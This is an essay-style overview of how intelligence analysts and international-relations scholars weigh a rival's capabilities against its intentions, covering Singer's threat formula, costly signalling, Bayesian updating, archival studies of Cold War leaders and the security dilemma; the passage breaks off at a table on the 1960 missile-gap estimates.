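# Capabilities versus intentions in threat assessment and arms control

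## What capability, intention and threat mean

In intelligence work and security studies, an actor's capability is what it could do with the forces, equipment and skills it has or could soon have. Its intention is what it plans to do, now or under stated conditions. A threat assessment is a judgement, based on both, of how much danger the actor poses. The distinction also matters in arms control, in which potential enemies agree to restrain their weapons, because a government can usually observe another's missiles and ships far more easily than its plans. More recently, the distinction has come up in artificial intelligence, where some proposed rules cover what a military system may do without a human decision but do not restrict the system itself.

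### Threat as a product

The best-known statement of how the two combine comes from J. David Singer, an American political scientist, who in 1958 wrote it as an equation:

Threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Both terms on the right are estimates, and the result is a perception. Singer was describing how officials judge danger, which may differ from the danger they are in. The habit was older than the equation. Vandepeer (2011), in *Rethinking Threat*, a doctoral thesis on intelligence analysis, traced the same pair of headings through British assessments from 1928 onwards and through the first American estimates of the Soviet atomic bomb. Analysts do not, as Vandepeer points out, put figures into the formula. Figures do show why Singer multiplied, though. Take three states, scored from 0 to 1 on invented scales:

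| State | Capability | Intent | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly armed ally | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.91 |
| Comparable rival | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.95 |
| Weakly armed enemy | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 | 0.92 |

Adding the scores makes the three states look about equally dangerous, but multiplying them makes the rival 25 times as threatening as the ally, which is much closer to how governments behave. When scores are multiplied, the factor near zero is the one to watch, because a small change in it can multiply the threat several times over. If each state gains 0.1 in capability, every sum rises by 0.1. The ally's product rises only from 0.009 to 0.010, while the weak enemy's rises sixfold, from 0.018 to 0.108, because its capability was near zero.

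Singer's example of the ally was Britain, which had a formidable military but did not alarm Washington. Richard Betts, another American political scientist, updated the example in 1998. Britain and France could destroy several dozen American cities with the missiles on their submarines, but American warning officers spent no time worrying about it. By contrast, Betts thought either Libya or Iran might well attempt a nuclear attack if it could, but he saw no reason yet to think that it could.

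Singer's formula has two weaknesses even when applied to states. First, its factors are not independent. Singer observed that each side's leaders tend to read the other's armaments as evidence of hostile intent. If estimated intent rises in proportion to estimated capability, a rival that doubles its forces will look four times as threatening, even if its plans have not changed. Second, the formula covers only deliberate harm. In 1962 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepares assessments for ministers, warned that a mechanical or electrical fault might launch a missile that no government meant to fire. Because intent in that case is zero, the formula gives a threat of zero despite the danger from the missile.

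### What a state owns, has ready and could build

Sherman Kent, a leading figure in American intelligence analysis during the Cold War, complained that analysts used "capability" to mean a feasible course of action, raw strength or a talent, often without saying which.

In its plainest sense, capability is what a state owns. When the CIA compared the armies facing each other in central Europe in 1977, it counted soldiers, tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, tactical aircraft and tactical nuclear weapons. Such inventories are easy to compare, but they mislead when readers take them for the whole of military power. A tank that lacks a trained crew or fuel adds little to that power. Analysts therefore need to estimate separately what a state has ready to use. Under American military doctrine, they look at leadership and command, readiness, supply and technical sophistication as well as the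 list of units.

Capability can also mean what a state could build. Kehm, in *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates*, written for American intelligence officers in the 1950s, gave the example of estimating how many hydrogen bombs, bombers and divisions the Soviet Union could have by 1959 while still meeting the needs of its civilian economy. Kehm insisted that a capability estimate should describe the forces an enemy will have at the time of the action, rather than the forces it has when the estimate is written. A country with enrichment plants and weapons physicists but no bomb may be only months from having one.

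Abbot Smith, writing in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (1956), separated "gross" capability, which ignores how others might respond, from "net" capability, which takes resistance into account. The estimate that China could send and supply about 150,000 troops in Indochina was gross, while the estimate that it could take the island of Quemoy if only Chinese Nationalist forces defended it was net. Kehm disliked the terms and argued that the Soviets could do almost anything if unopposed, so a gross capability has no practical meaning. This seems right for war planning, but Smith's distinction is still useful for reading treaties, since negotiators limit objects they can count and leave each side's planners to work out what the remaining objects could achieve against a defence.

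### Plans for now, for later and for "if"

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff define intent as an aim or design to execute a specified course of action. Australia's domestic security service defines it as the desire to cause harm combined with the subject's confidence in its own capacity to do so, which makes a belief about capability part of intent. Both definitions omit an important detail, which is when the plan applies.

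Present plans are what the leadership has decided to do, and an analyst with a well-placed source may learn them. Future plans are harder to learn because they may not exist yet. A government can describe its present aims honestly and then change them after an election, a coup or a bad harvest. Conditional plans are what the leadership would do in particular circumstances, such as an attack. Nuclear deterrence consists largely of conditional plans. A state that has no wish to start a war may still plan to retaliate very violently if it is invaded.

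Misreading a conditional plan can start a war that neither side wants. The same 1962 British assessment listed ways this might happen. The first was that one side would misjudge what the other considered intolerable, and the second was that one side would wrongly believe the other had lost its resolve to use nuclear weapons if pressed too far. In either case, both governments' present plans could be entirely defensive.

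Estimates of intention also depend on what the analyst accepts as evidence. Around 1950, American and British agencies agreed about Soviet capabilities, so their disagreement about the Soviet threat came entirely from their different estimates of Soviet intentions. The historian Matthew Perl, whose comparison Vandepeer cites, attributed these different estimates to the Americans inferring Soviet aims from communist ideology, while the British gave more weight to what the Soviet Union had done.

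### Doctrine and posture

Doctrine and posture fall between weapons and plans. Doctrine is the principles by which armed forces train and expect to fight. Posture is how a state arranges its forces, including where it bases them, how quickly they could move and what supplies are kept with them. An armoured division near a border, with bridging equipment and full fuel dumps, can have the same tanks as one kept in depots far inland. But its posture is stronger evidence of what its government intends, or at least of what the government wants to be able to do at short notice.

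Kehm wrote of a "grey zone" where capabilities and intentions merge, and much of it consists of doctrine and posture. Doctrine is closer to intention because officers write it as guidance for action, though they write it for many contingencies that their government hopes will never happen. Posture is closer to capability because it is physical and outsiders can see it. A 1984 CIA report on warning of war in Europe treated the movement and preparation of forces as the least ambiguous sign that war was coming. Yet intelligence agencies saw the Egyptian build-up before the October 1973 war and the Iraqi build-up before the 1990 invasion of Kuwait, and misread the purpose of both.

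### Attackers without armies

Singer had states in mind, but governments later applied the same two headings, capability and intent, to terrorist groups. Vandepeer argues that this works badly, mainly because the formula starts with a known actor, such as the Soviet Union. In 2006 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that the first challenge was to find the people who meant harm, and that MI5 and the police were then dealing with around 200 groups or networks and more than 1,600 identified individuals. A year later the next head of MI5 reported that the number of individuals had risen by a quarter, and thought that about as many again remained unknown. Officials have no estimate of capability or intent for a person nobody has identified, and they can easily mistake the missing estimate for a low score.

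Counting weapons is also a poor way to measure a terrorist group's capability. On 11 September 2001, nineteen men killed nearly 3,000 people with airliners they had hijacked that morning. An inventory of their weapons the day before would have shown almost nothing. Agencies have often instead taken a successful attack as proof that the group still has both the will and the means for another. Vandepeer objects that an attack can use up a capability, since the attackers may be dead and the targets better guarded.

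Some analysts have tried to fix the formula by adding terms. Richard Pilch, writing on biological terrorism, multiplied capability and intent by the vulnerability of the target. Vandepeer doubts that this helps much when attacker and target are both ill-defined, because each new term is then another unknown. That criticism seems fair, but the wider critique applies less to relations between states, where the actors are known and their armies can be counted. Arms control treaties are almost all between states.

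### Why forces and plans differ as evidence

Vandepeer sorts the evidence into three classes. A measure, such as a count of missiles, bears directly on capability. A proxy-measure lets analysts infer a capability they cannot see. An indicator is an observable fact from which they infer an intention. Analysts have only indicators for intentions, because a plan is internal to the people who hold it.

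American estimates of Soviet long-range missiles show how much the type of evidence matters. In the late 1950s, analysts inferred missile numbers mostly from activity at test ranges, the launch of Sputnik, a slowdown in Soviet bomber production, and Soviet leaders' statements about how many missiles their factories were making. From 1961, regular satellite photography let analysts see launchers. President Lyndon Johnson later said, "Because of the satellites, I know how many missiles the enemy has." Analysts never gained a comparable way to observe plans.

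Capabilities and intentions also differ in how quickly they can change. Forces take years and a great deal of money to build, so last year's count is still a decent guide to this year's. Australian defence planners wrote in 1971 that they could expect years of warning of any change in Indonesia's capability and, more optimistically, in its intention. Plans can change much faster. Kehm recalls an instructor at the US Army's staff college who argued for estimating capabilities by telling the story of a German general in the First World War who changed his mind four times in one day and issued three different orders. An analyst who had obtained the first order would have had accurate intelligence that was out of date by evening.

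Kehm did not conclude that analysts should leave out intentions. He thought a nation's intentions were easier to estimate than a single commander's, because they are shaped by its past conduct, internal politics and economy, which outsiders can study. But he also thought that nobody could measure intentions as precisely as capabilities, and that deception was a real danger. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, similarly argues that leaders bluff and posture in their public statements, and that it has often been rational for analysts with limited time to favour capabilities they can observe.

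The contrast between capability and intention is one of degree, because evidence of capability, such as a photograph of a building, can also need a lot of interpretation. In 1962 the American ambassador to the United Nations correctly presented aerial photographs as evidence of Soviet missiles in Cuba. When Secretary of State Colin Powell used satellite images in the same forum in 2003 to argue that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, he was wrong. Scholars also dispute how far one state can know another's intentions, and planning on capability alone has drawbacks.

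### The terms of arms control

Arms control is mutual restraint by potential enemies in the number, type, deployment or use of weapons. They may keep large arsenals and continue to distrust each other.

Monitoring means gathering information about the conduct of a party to a treaty. Verification means using that information to judge whether the party is complying. Two governments can agree on what a photograph shows and still disagree about whether it shows a violation. National technical means are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, which it can use to monitor another party without entering that party's territory.

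Breakout means exceeding a limit fast enough to gain an advantage before the other side can respond. It depends on what a state could build. Suppose two states are each allowed 1,000 launchers, and one secretly starts to add 20 a month. If the other needs three months to notice and six more to begin matching the increase, the violator gains a lead of 180 launchers. Better monitoring can shorten the time the other state needs to notice, but not the time it then needs to begin matching the increase.

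Limits come in three kinds. Two of them apply to hardware, meaning what a party may build, own or deploy. A limit on quantity caps how many of something a party may have, and a limit on quality restricts what each item may be like. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 contained both. It capped the total tonnage of capital ships, the largest class of warship, at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 tons for Japan. It also barred new capital ships from exceeding 35,000 tons or carrying guns larger than 16 inches.

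A limit on behaviour, or limit on conduct, restricts what a party may do with its capabilities. Under the Geneva Protocol of 1925, states promised not to use chemical or biological weapons in war but remained free to make and store them. An inspector could have counted every gas shell in a state's depots without learning whether the state meant to keep that promise.

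## Whether one state can know another's intentions

Governments have to judge from indirect evidence whether a rival will keep a promise about its conduct, and scholars of international relations disagree about how good such evidence can be. Sebastian Rosato argued in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014) that neither a great power's domestic character nor its behaviour reliably shows others what it intends. Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen disputed this in *Correspondence* (2015), an exchange of letters with Rosato. Glaser and Kydd have worked on how states can show peaceful aims through their military choices, and Haas and Owen on how ideology shapes the threats that leaders perceive.

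The dispute matters because the right policy towards a rival depends on why it is arming. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, separates greedy states from insecure ones. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state by building up forces and showing resolve. Doing the same to an insecure state may frighten it into arming further. This is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe.

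### Access to the plans

Rosato defines intentions as a state's plans to threaten or use force over the medium to long term. The people who make these plans know them firsthand, but other governments seldom do. Rosato's 2015 policy brief for International Security, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, argues that this is true even of open democracies such as the United States, where only a handful of officials know the plans for using force against major rivals. These officials want to keep the plans secret, face little pressure to reveal them, and can lie if pressed.

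Many of Rosato's opponents accept this but argue that a government can infer another's plans without direct access to them. Some also think that states occasionally get first-hand access. Rosato rejects both replies in *Against Optimism*, a chapter of a 2021 book, and concludes that great powers can almost never trust each other. *Sebastian Rosato, Intentions in Great Power Politics*, Irfan's 2023 review of the book, raises a problem for both sides. Intentions exist in the minds of individuals, and it is unclear how the intentions of several leaders combine into the intention of a state. A spy who learned exactly what one minister wanted might still be wrong about what the government would do.

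First-hand access to another state's plans is rare, but that alone does not establish Rosato's conclusion. Governments rarely get first-hand access to a rival's arsenal either, yet American analysts counted Soviet launchers with confidence from satellite photographs. The argument therefore depends on the quality of the indirect evidence about plans. Rosato thinks this evidence is poor because a state's declarations, interests and actions usually fit peaceful plans about as well as hostile ones.

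### Words, interests and ideology

A state that plans to attack has reason to sound peaceful so that its victims relax, and a peaceful state may sound aggressive to deter attackers. Rosato adds that all states follow the advice of the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping to conceal their capacities and plans until they are ready to act. Scholars call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. A liar could make such a statement as easily as an honest speaker, so listeners should ignore it.

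Kydd replies that leaders can face a penalty for going back on some public statements. A leader who has preached peace to voters for years may lose their support by starting a war, a penalty known as an audience cost. Rosato answers that elected leaders can use their authority, their reputation for expertise and their access to secret information to win the public over. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, gives another reason for doubt. Voters are more likely to punish leaders for making concessions than for showing strength, and in experiments the audience costs of broken assurances have been weaker than those of broken threats, or absent. A president who broke a promise of restraint towards an unpopular rival might therefore lose very little support.

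Rosato doubts that a state's interests are a better guide to its intentions than its words. A state that seeks only security should be less dangerous than one that seeks hegemony, but he objects that scholars with full archives and hindsight still argue about which of these Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted. A second objection is that a state that wants only security may plan to get it by destroying its rivals. The second objection seems right, and it means that learning a state's motive is only part of learning its plan.

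Haas and Owen focus instead on ideology. Owen argues that liberal states tend to trust other states they regard as liberal. Haas studied how American leaders came to trust the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in the 1980s. According to *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo 2013), Haas concluded that most of them believed in Gorbachev's liberalism only after he proposed major democratic institutions, and that greater tolerance and respect for human rights had not been enough to convince them.

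Rosato's main counterexample is the First World War, in which Germany fought four other liberal great powers (Britain, France, Italy and the United States). The example depends on counting Imperial Germany as liberal, although its chancellor answered to the emperor rather than to parliament. Rosato also says that democracies are no more peaceful than other states, but the better-supported claim is that democracies rarely fight each other, which could be true even if they often fight other states. Still, shared ideology would be of little use as evidence of intentions between the United States and China, which do not share one.

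### Arms, institutions and past conduct

Glaser and Kydd put most weight on actions as evidence of a state's intentions. A state can cut its forces, pass up easy chances to expand, or buy weapons that are useful mainly for defence. A state that wants to expand gives up a lot by doing any of these, more than a state that does not. Other scholars add that a state can join institutions that restrict its use of force.

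Rosato answers that great powers rarely make deep cuts, because cuts would leave them vulnerable and make them look irresolute. Governments at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and great powers have too many missions to buy only one sort. Past conduct is a good guide only while the leader, the leader's goals and circumstances at home and abroad all stay the same.

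Rosato argues that membership in international institutions reveals little about a state's intentions, because the Concert of Europe, the League of Nations and the United Nations neither required members to renounce force explicitly nor allowed penalties for breaking the rules. This goes too far for the UN, whose Charter prohibits the threat or use of force and lets the Security Council impose sanctions. But the Council's five permanent members can veto sanctions against themselves, so his conclusion still holds for them.

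Deep cuts are rare, but the end of the Cold War looks like an exception. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union gave up more missiles than the United States did, and in December 1988 Gorbachev announced large unilateral cuts to Soviet forces in Eastern Europe. Rosato's book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, covers this case and four others in which great powers supposedly trusted each other, including Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906. Rosato finds that they remained acutely uncertain of each other's intentions. According to Irfan, Rosato argues that the Soviet Union and Britain each stopped competing because they ran short of resources. Irfan objects that a state too poor to compete may no longer be a great power, in which case we can't learn much about rivalry between great powers from the Soviet example.

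### How a costly signal changes an estimate

A costly signal is an act that a hostile state would be less willing to perform than a peaceful one. The name is slightly misleading because, as Yoder points out, the act must harm a sender who is lying but need not harm an honest one. A state can tie its hands by arranging to suffer a penalty later if it breaks its word, which an honest state never does. Or it can sink costs by accepting a loss now whatever happens later, for example by destroying missiles. Yoder finds that the main ways of signalling peaceful aims nearly all involve some sunk costs. For instance, a state that disarms to reassure one neighbour is weaker against all the others.

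Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how little a government learns from a pledge that is easy for a hostile state to make. Suppose the government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is hostile, and the rival then pledges not to attack. If 95% of peaceful states and 90% of hostile ones would make such a pledge, then out of 100 of each, 95 peaceful states and 90 hostile ones would make it. The chance that the rival is hostile is therefore 90 out of 185, or about 49%, which is almost the same as before the pledge. A promise about how a state will use military AI would be no more informative if hostile states were as ready to make it.

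Suppose instead that the rival scraps much of its attacking force, and that 60% of peaceful states would do this but only 10% of hostile ones. Out of 100 states of each kind, 60 peaceful and 10 hostile ones would do so, and the chance that the rival is hostile falls to 10 out of 70, or about 14%. The table also shows the chance of hostility if the rival does nothing.

| Signal | Peaceful states that send it | Hostile states that send it | Chance of hostility if sent | Chance of hostility if not sent |
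|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | 95% | 90% | 49% | 67% |
| Costly reduction | 60% | 10% | 14% | 69% |

As the last column shows, refusing the pledge is much more informative than making it, because nearly every state would make it. This is a reason to ask for pledges even if one expects to learn little from hearing them.

A quicker method is to multiply the odds of hostility by the ratio of the two percentages. For the reduction, this ratio is 10 to 60, so the odds fall to a sixth of what they were. A government that began 90% sure its rival was hostile, at odds of 9 to 1, would end at 9 to 6, or 60%. It would still think its rival was probably hostile, after a signal that had nearly convinced a less suspicious government otherwise.

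The same rule explains the appeal of combining many weak clues, another argument Rosato rejects in *Against Optimism*. If three clues are independent, and each is half as likely to come from a hostile state as from a peaceful one, together they would lower the chance of hostility from 50% to 11%. But a government that is deceiving its rivals will usually make its speeches, diplomats and newspapers all give the same impression, so three such clues provide little more evidence than one.

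### Whether a signal of the right cost exists

Pessimists doubt that real signals separate peaceful from hostile states as clearly as the example's 60% and 10%. Yoder and Haynes describe this objection as a "Goldilocks problem" in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020). Disarming is too dangerous even for a peaceful government if the state feels unsafe, but if the state feels safe, the risk is low enough for a hostile government to disarm as a trick. In the example, if half of all hostile states copied the reduction, seeing it would lower the estimated chance of hostility only to 45%. If only 6% of peaceful states and 1% of hostile ones dared to make the reduction, it would be as informative as before, but other governments would rarely see one.

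Kydd's answer is a mathematical model, a game in which two states meet twice and the first meeting can be for lower stakes. Each state knows whether it is itself peaceful or hostile but does not know about the other. At each meeting both choose at the same moment whether to cooperate. In Yoder and Haynes's version, each gets 1 point more from mutual cooperation than a state gets from exploiting the other if it is peaceful, and 1 point less if it is hostile:

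| Outcome for the state | Peaceful state | Hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits the other | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| The other exploits it | −1 | −1 |

The points at the first meeting are multiplied by a number α, so if α = 0.5, half as much is at stake as at the second.

A hostile state always loses α by cooperating at the first meeting, since it gets α instead of 2α, or −α instead of 0. A peaceful state loses α by cooperating if the other side does not cooperate, and gains α if it does. Let t be the chance that the other state is peaceful. A hostile state that pretends to be peaceful at first can expect to gain 2t at the second meeting, so pretending leaves it worse off if α is more than 2t. A peaceful state can also expect 2t from cooperation at the second meeting, but its expected loss at the first is only α(1 − 2t), so it will risk cooperating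 if α is less than 2t/(1 − 2t).

For any t between zero and one half, the upper limit is higher than the lower one, so some level of stakes always separates peaceful states from hostile ones. This is Kydd's result, and it shows that pessimists cannot rule out reassurance on logical grounds alone. If t is one third, the first meeting must be worth between about 0.67 and 2 times the second, which is easy to arrange. If t is 10%, it must be worth between 0.20 and 0.25 times the second. Leaders who deeply distrust each other would therefore have to set the stakes within a narrow range, and nobody can measure stakes to the nearest 5%. The model also leaves out third countries, against which a state may need the weapons it is giving up.

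### Plans that do not exist yet

Rosato thinks future intentions are the hardest to know, because new leaders or shifts in power, technology or alliances can lead any government to revise its plans. Optimists reply that a state's present intentions are evidence of its later ones.

A state's actions can be evidence of its intentions, but that evidence loses value with time. Suppose a rival that cut its forces now has a 14% chance of being hostile. If 3% of peaceful governments turned hostile each year and none turned back, that chance would rise to about 37% after ten years. The 3% is invented, and may be far too high for some pairs of states. Still, any government that relies on an old signal has to allow for the chance that the rival's intentions have changed since.

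The intentions of rising powers are especially hard to judge. Yoder argues that a hostile state has reason to behave well while it is weak, because early aggression would lead stronger states to hold it back. Peaceful and hostile rising powers therefore behave alike when other states most need to tell them apart. In the early 2000s China had done little to challenge the international order, but some American observers noted that even a hostile China would have cooperated at that stage to keep growing. A peaceful rising power can also look worse than it is. In the late nineteenth century the United States kept its tariffs high, and Britain struggled to judge whether it shared Britain's preference for open trade or was simply enjoying access to markets that Britain kept open anyway.

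Scholars still disagree about how to judge China's intentions. One letter in *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026) disputes an article that read Chinese official statements as evidence of unchanging intentions. The letter argues that even if Beijing's goals have stayed the same, it has become more willing to take risks as its capabilities have grown. If that is correct, an observer could be right about a state's goals for decades and still fail to foresee its plans, because a state may pursue plans that it would have ruled out when it was weaker.

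### What leaders and intelligence services went by

Rosato and the critics argue mainly about what governments could know. Yarhi-Milo went through more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to see what evidence governments used. The study covers British views of Nazi Germany from 1934 to 1939, the Carter administration's views of the Soviet Union from 1977 to 1980, and the second Reagan administration's from 1985 to 1988.

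Yarhi-Milo compared three hypotheses. Under the capabilities thesis, observers infer intentions from the size of a rival's forces and changes in them. Under the behaviour thesis, they go by other costly acts, such as invading a country, withdrawing from one or signing a binding treaty. Yarhi-Milo's own selective attention thesis predicts that leaders will favour evidence that fits their existing beliefs or is vivid, such as the impression a foreign leader makes in person, while intelligence services will favour whatever they know most about, usually weapons. For each case, Yarhi-Milo checked whether assessments changed when each thesis predicted they would, and what reasons people gave at the time.

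The intelligence services did judge intentions by weapons. In the late 1970s American agencies expected Soviet policy to become more assertive as Soviet strength grew, and the agencies that thought the Soviet Union was stronger also thought it was more aggressive. In the 1980s they treated Gorbachev's concessions as tactics, and they did not revise their view of Soviet aims until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan had. The British Chiefs of Staff likewise judged the danger of war from the pace of German rearmament. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but Germany went to war more than two years before that date. Yarhi-Milo noted that the American reasoning was partly circular, because analysts assumed certain Soviet intentions when they projected future Soviet forces and then inferred Soviet intentions from those projections.

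Leaders paid much less attention to weapons when they judged intentions. In February 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, gave the president a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant but left out military capabilities. Brzezinski, from the start the most suspicious of the group, took Soviet involvement in Ethiopia as a sign of a larger design. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance thought the Soviets were only taking opportunities as they came, and saw even the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 as an aberration. But the invasion changed Carter's mind, partly because he had met the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev six months earlier and felt personally deceived.

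Personal impressions also mattered to Reagan. The Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and Gorbachev's proposals for competitive elections, both in 1988, were costly signals of the kind Glaser and Kydd describe, and they impressed him. But he also repeatedly cited what he had seen of Gorbachev at their four summits. His defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had much less contact with Soviet leaders and never changed his mind about Soviet intentions. Weinberger wrote in 1990 that neither the INF Treaty nor the withdrawal meant that Moscow had given up its aggressive designs. His position may have been rational. If he believed that a hostile Soviet leader was as likely to make those concessions as a non-hostile one, then by Bayes' rule they should not have changed his view. People who accept the rule can still disagree about the probabilities, and there are too few cases to estimate them reliably.

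After meeting Hitler in September 1938, British Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain wrote that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon". In the following months, intelligence reports indicated that Hitler was seriously considering an attack in the west. Such reports are about as close as governments usually get to first-hand access to a leader's intentions. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, thought they were impossible to ignore, but Chamberlain preferred the reassurances of the British ambassador in Berlin until Germany invaded Czechoslovakia in March 1939.

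Yarhi-Milo finds strong support for the selective attention thesis in all three cases, and moderate support for the behaviour thesis as an account of leaders. She finds that the capabilities thesis describes intelligence services fairly well but leaders badly.

Three cases are too few to say how often leaders reason in these ways. All three involve Western democracies judging dictatorships, because the archives of undemocratic states reveal too little about what their officials thought. The evidence on British intelligence is thinner than the rest, since political reporting was the Foreign Office's job. But the cases are enough to refute the claim that governments always assume the worst about a well-armed rival. They also show that officials in the same government can read the same costly signal in opposite ways.

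The cases do not settle whether intentions can be known, because Yarhi-Milo chose not to assess whether the observers were right. Judging a foreign leader in person misled Chamberlain disastrously but seems to have served Reagan well. Counting weapons was not reliable either, since the experts who did it were slow to recognise the change under Gorbachev.

### How people read signals in the laboratory

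Archives cannot show how Reagan would have reacted to a smaller concession, but experiments can vary a concession's size directly. Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, play Kydd's game for money. A computer assigned each player a type, peaceful or hostile, and told players the probability that their partner was peaceful (one third, one half or two thirds). They varied the stakes of the first round from 0.2 to 2 times those of the second. After the first round, players guessed their partner's type and said how sure they were.

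Cooperation was better evidence that a player was peaceful when the first-round stakes were higher. Peaceful players sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. Players also trusted a cooperative partner more when the stakes had been higher. Pairs of peaceful players were most likely to cooperate in the second round after moderate first-round stakes, as Kydd's model predicts.

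The effects were much smaller than the model predicts. In the model, two peaceful players always end up cooperating in 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust that Yoder and Haynes tried. But when real players began with only a one-third chance that their partner was peaceful, peaceful pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80% of the time, even at middling stakes. The test was also easy in some ways, because the players knew the exact odds and payoffs and could see exactly what their partner had done, which leaders never can. However, the players couldn't talk to each other, as leaders can for years.

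In survey experiments on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the American public's reactions were closer to Weinberger's. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds, so the costly signal drove opinions further apart.

### How sure a government needs to be

Much of the disagreement is about what "confident" means. If it means nearly certain, Rosato is right that great powers are hardly ever confident of each other's intentions, and Yoder and Haynes's players were not confident either, even under much better conditions. If it means sure enough to act, whether a government can be confident depends on what it stands to lose.

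Suppose a precaution costs 10 units and would prevent a loss if the rival is hostile. After the costly reduction, the chance of hostility is about 14%. If the possible loss is 50 units, the expected loss is about 7 and the precaution isn't worth taking, but if the possible loss is 1,000, the expected loss is about 143 and the precaution is worthwhile. The government can skip the precaution once the chance of hostility is below 20% in the first case, but only once it is below 1% in the second. So the same evidence could justify reducing a border garrison without justifying giving up a nuclear deterrent.

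Rosato's prediction that the United States and China are bound to compete intensely therefore needs the further premise that misplaced trust would do so much harm that neither country could realistically become confident enough to trust the other. This is plausible for decisions on which a country's survival depends, but much less so for a limited agreement that either side could leave without much harm if it found that the other had cheated.

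## Worst-case planning and its costs

In worst-case planning, a government prepares for the most harmful thing a rival could do, regardless of how likely it is. A government may plan this way when it doubts it can learn the rival's intentions. The alternative is to weigh each danger by its likelihood, which for an attack requires estimating the rival's intentions.

### Possibility and probability

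Realists, who explain international politics mainly by states' pursuit of power and security, disagree about whether states plan for the worst case. Stephen Brooks's *Dueling Realisms* (1997) traces the disagreement to their assumptions about risk. Neorealists such as Kenneth Waltz assume that states respond to the mere possibility of conflict, so a rational state always tries to match the forces of anyone who might attack it. Other realists, whom Brooks calls postclassical, assume that states respond to the probability of conflict. Such a state may let its defences weaken if attack is unlikely and the savings would greatly help its economy. Brooks's examples include Britain in the mid-1930s, which shows that this gamble can fail.

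Suppose an attack would cause a country 100 units of losses, the chance of one is 5%, and a defence costing 8 units would reliably prevent those losses. The expected loss is 5% of 100, or 5 units, which is less than the defence costs. A planner who goes by probability would therefore buy the defence only if the chance of attack rose above 8%. A worst-case planner compares the cost of 8 with the full loss of 100 and buys it. This planner would buy it even if the chance were one in a million, and would pay up to 100 units.

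Neorealists defend worst-case planning on the grounds that war can destroy a state, that a friendly rival may turn hostile, and that a state can't count on anyone else to protect it. Brooks replies that even if all this is true, a rational state need not ignore probability. Neorealists usually trace worst-case planning to anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. But anarchy is the same whether the chance of attack is 5% or 50%, so it can't explain why a state would arm in both cases. Brooks concludes that the theory depends on the psychological assumption that leaders are characteristically very fearful.

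### When the rival reasons the same way

The example so far leaves out the rival's reaction. Most forces that protect a country could also help it attack, so the rival will see them as a danger. Suppose that an unarmed country faces a 20% chance of attack if its rival is armed, against 5% if the rival is unarmed. If both arm, their forces cancel out and the chance for each goes back to 5%. Adding the 8 units that the forces cost gives each country's total expected cost:

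| | Rival does not arm | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Country does not arm | 5 | 20 |
| Country arms | 8 | 13 |

If both countries plan by probability and trust each other to do so, neither arms and each has a loss of 5. But a country that plans for the worst case arms anyway. The other then faces a loss of 13 if it arms and 20 if it doesn't, so it does better to arm even if it still plans by probability, and both end up with a loss of 13. The percentages are only each side's estimates, so this can happen even if neither country ever meant to attack.

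Suspicion is enough to produce the same result. If a country sees a chance *p* that its rival will arm, its expected loss is 5 + 15*p* if it stays unarmed and 8 + 5*p* if it arms, so arming brings the smaller loss once *p* is above 30%. Two countries that both plan by probability will therefore both arm if each puts the chance that the other is a worst-case planner above 30%.

This is the security dilemma, and *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Robert Jervis, 1978) gave the standard account of it. One of Jervis's examples is a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway towards Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The writer reasoned that if Britain and Russia both built railways there, Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing, but if only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off, so on balance it was better to build. Jervis noticed that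 the memorandum left out the cheapest outcome, in which neither side built.

Jervis argues that officials who don't understand the security dilemma think extra arms cost only money, so when in doubt they "play it safe" and buy more. They also misread the rival's complaints. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that any nation claiming the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the Biblical saying that the guilty flee when no man pursues. By that reasoning, the Soviet Union would have confirmed its guilt by objecting, even if it objected out of fear. Jervis thinks the lost benefits of cooperation and the added danger of a needless war usually matter more than the money spent on weapons.

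Geography can ease the dilemma. After the Napoleonic Wars, the sea protected Britain, so it could wait until an aggressor had shown itself, but Austria could not because strong powers surrounded it. States can also make the opposite mistake. Jervis argues that British leaders in the 1930s, partly because of how they understood the causes of the First World War, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances that they could satisfy.

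### The missile gap

From 1957 to 1961 many American officials feared that the Soviet Union was getting far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. The Soviets had tested one in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history, compare the launcher numbers that American agencies projected in an estimate of February 1960 with those that analysts later established:

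| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' projection | Air Force projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
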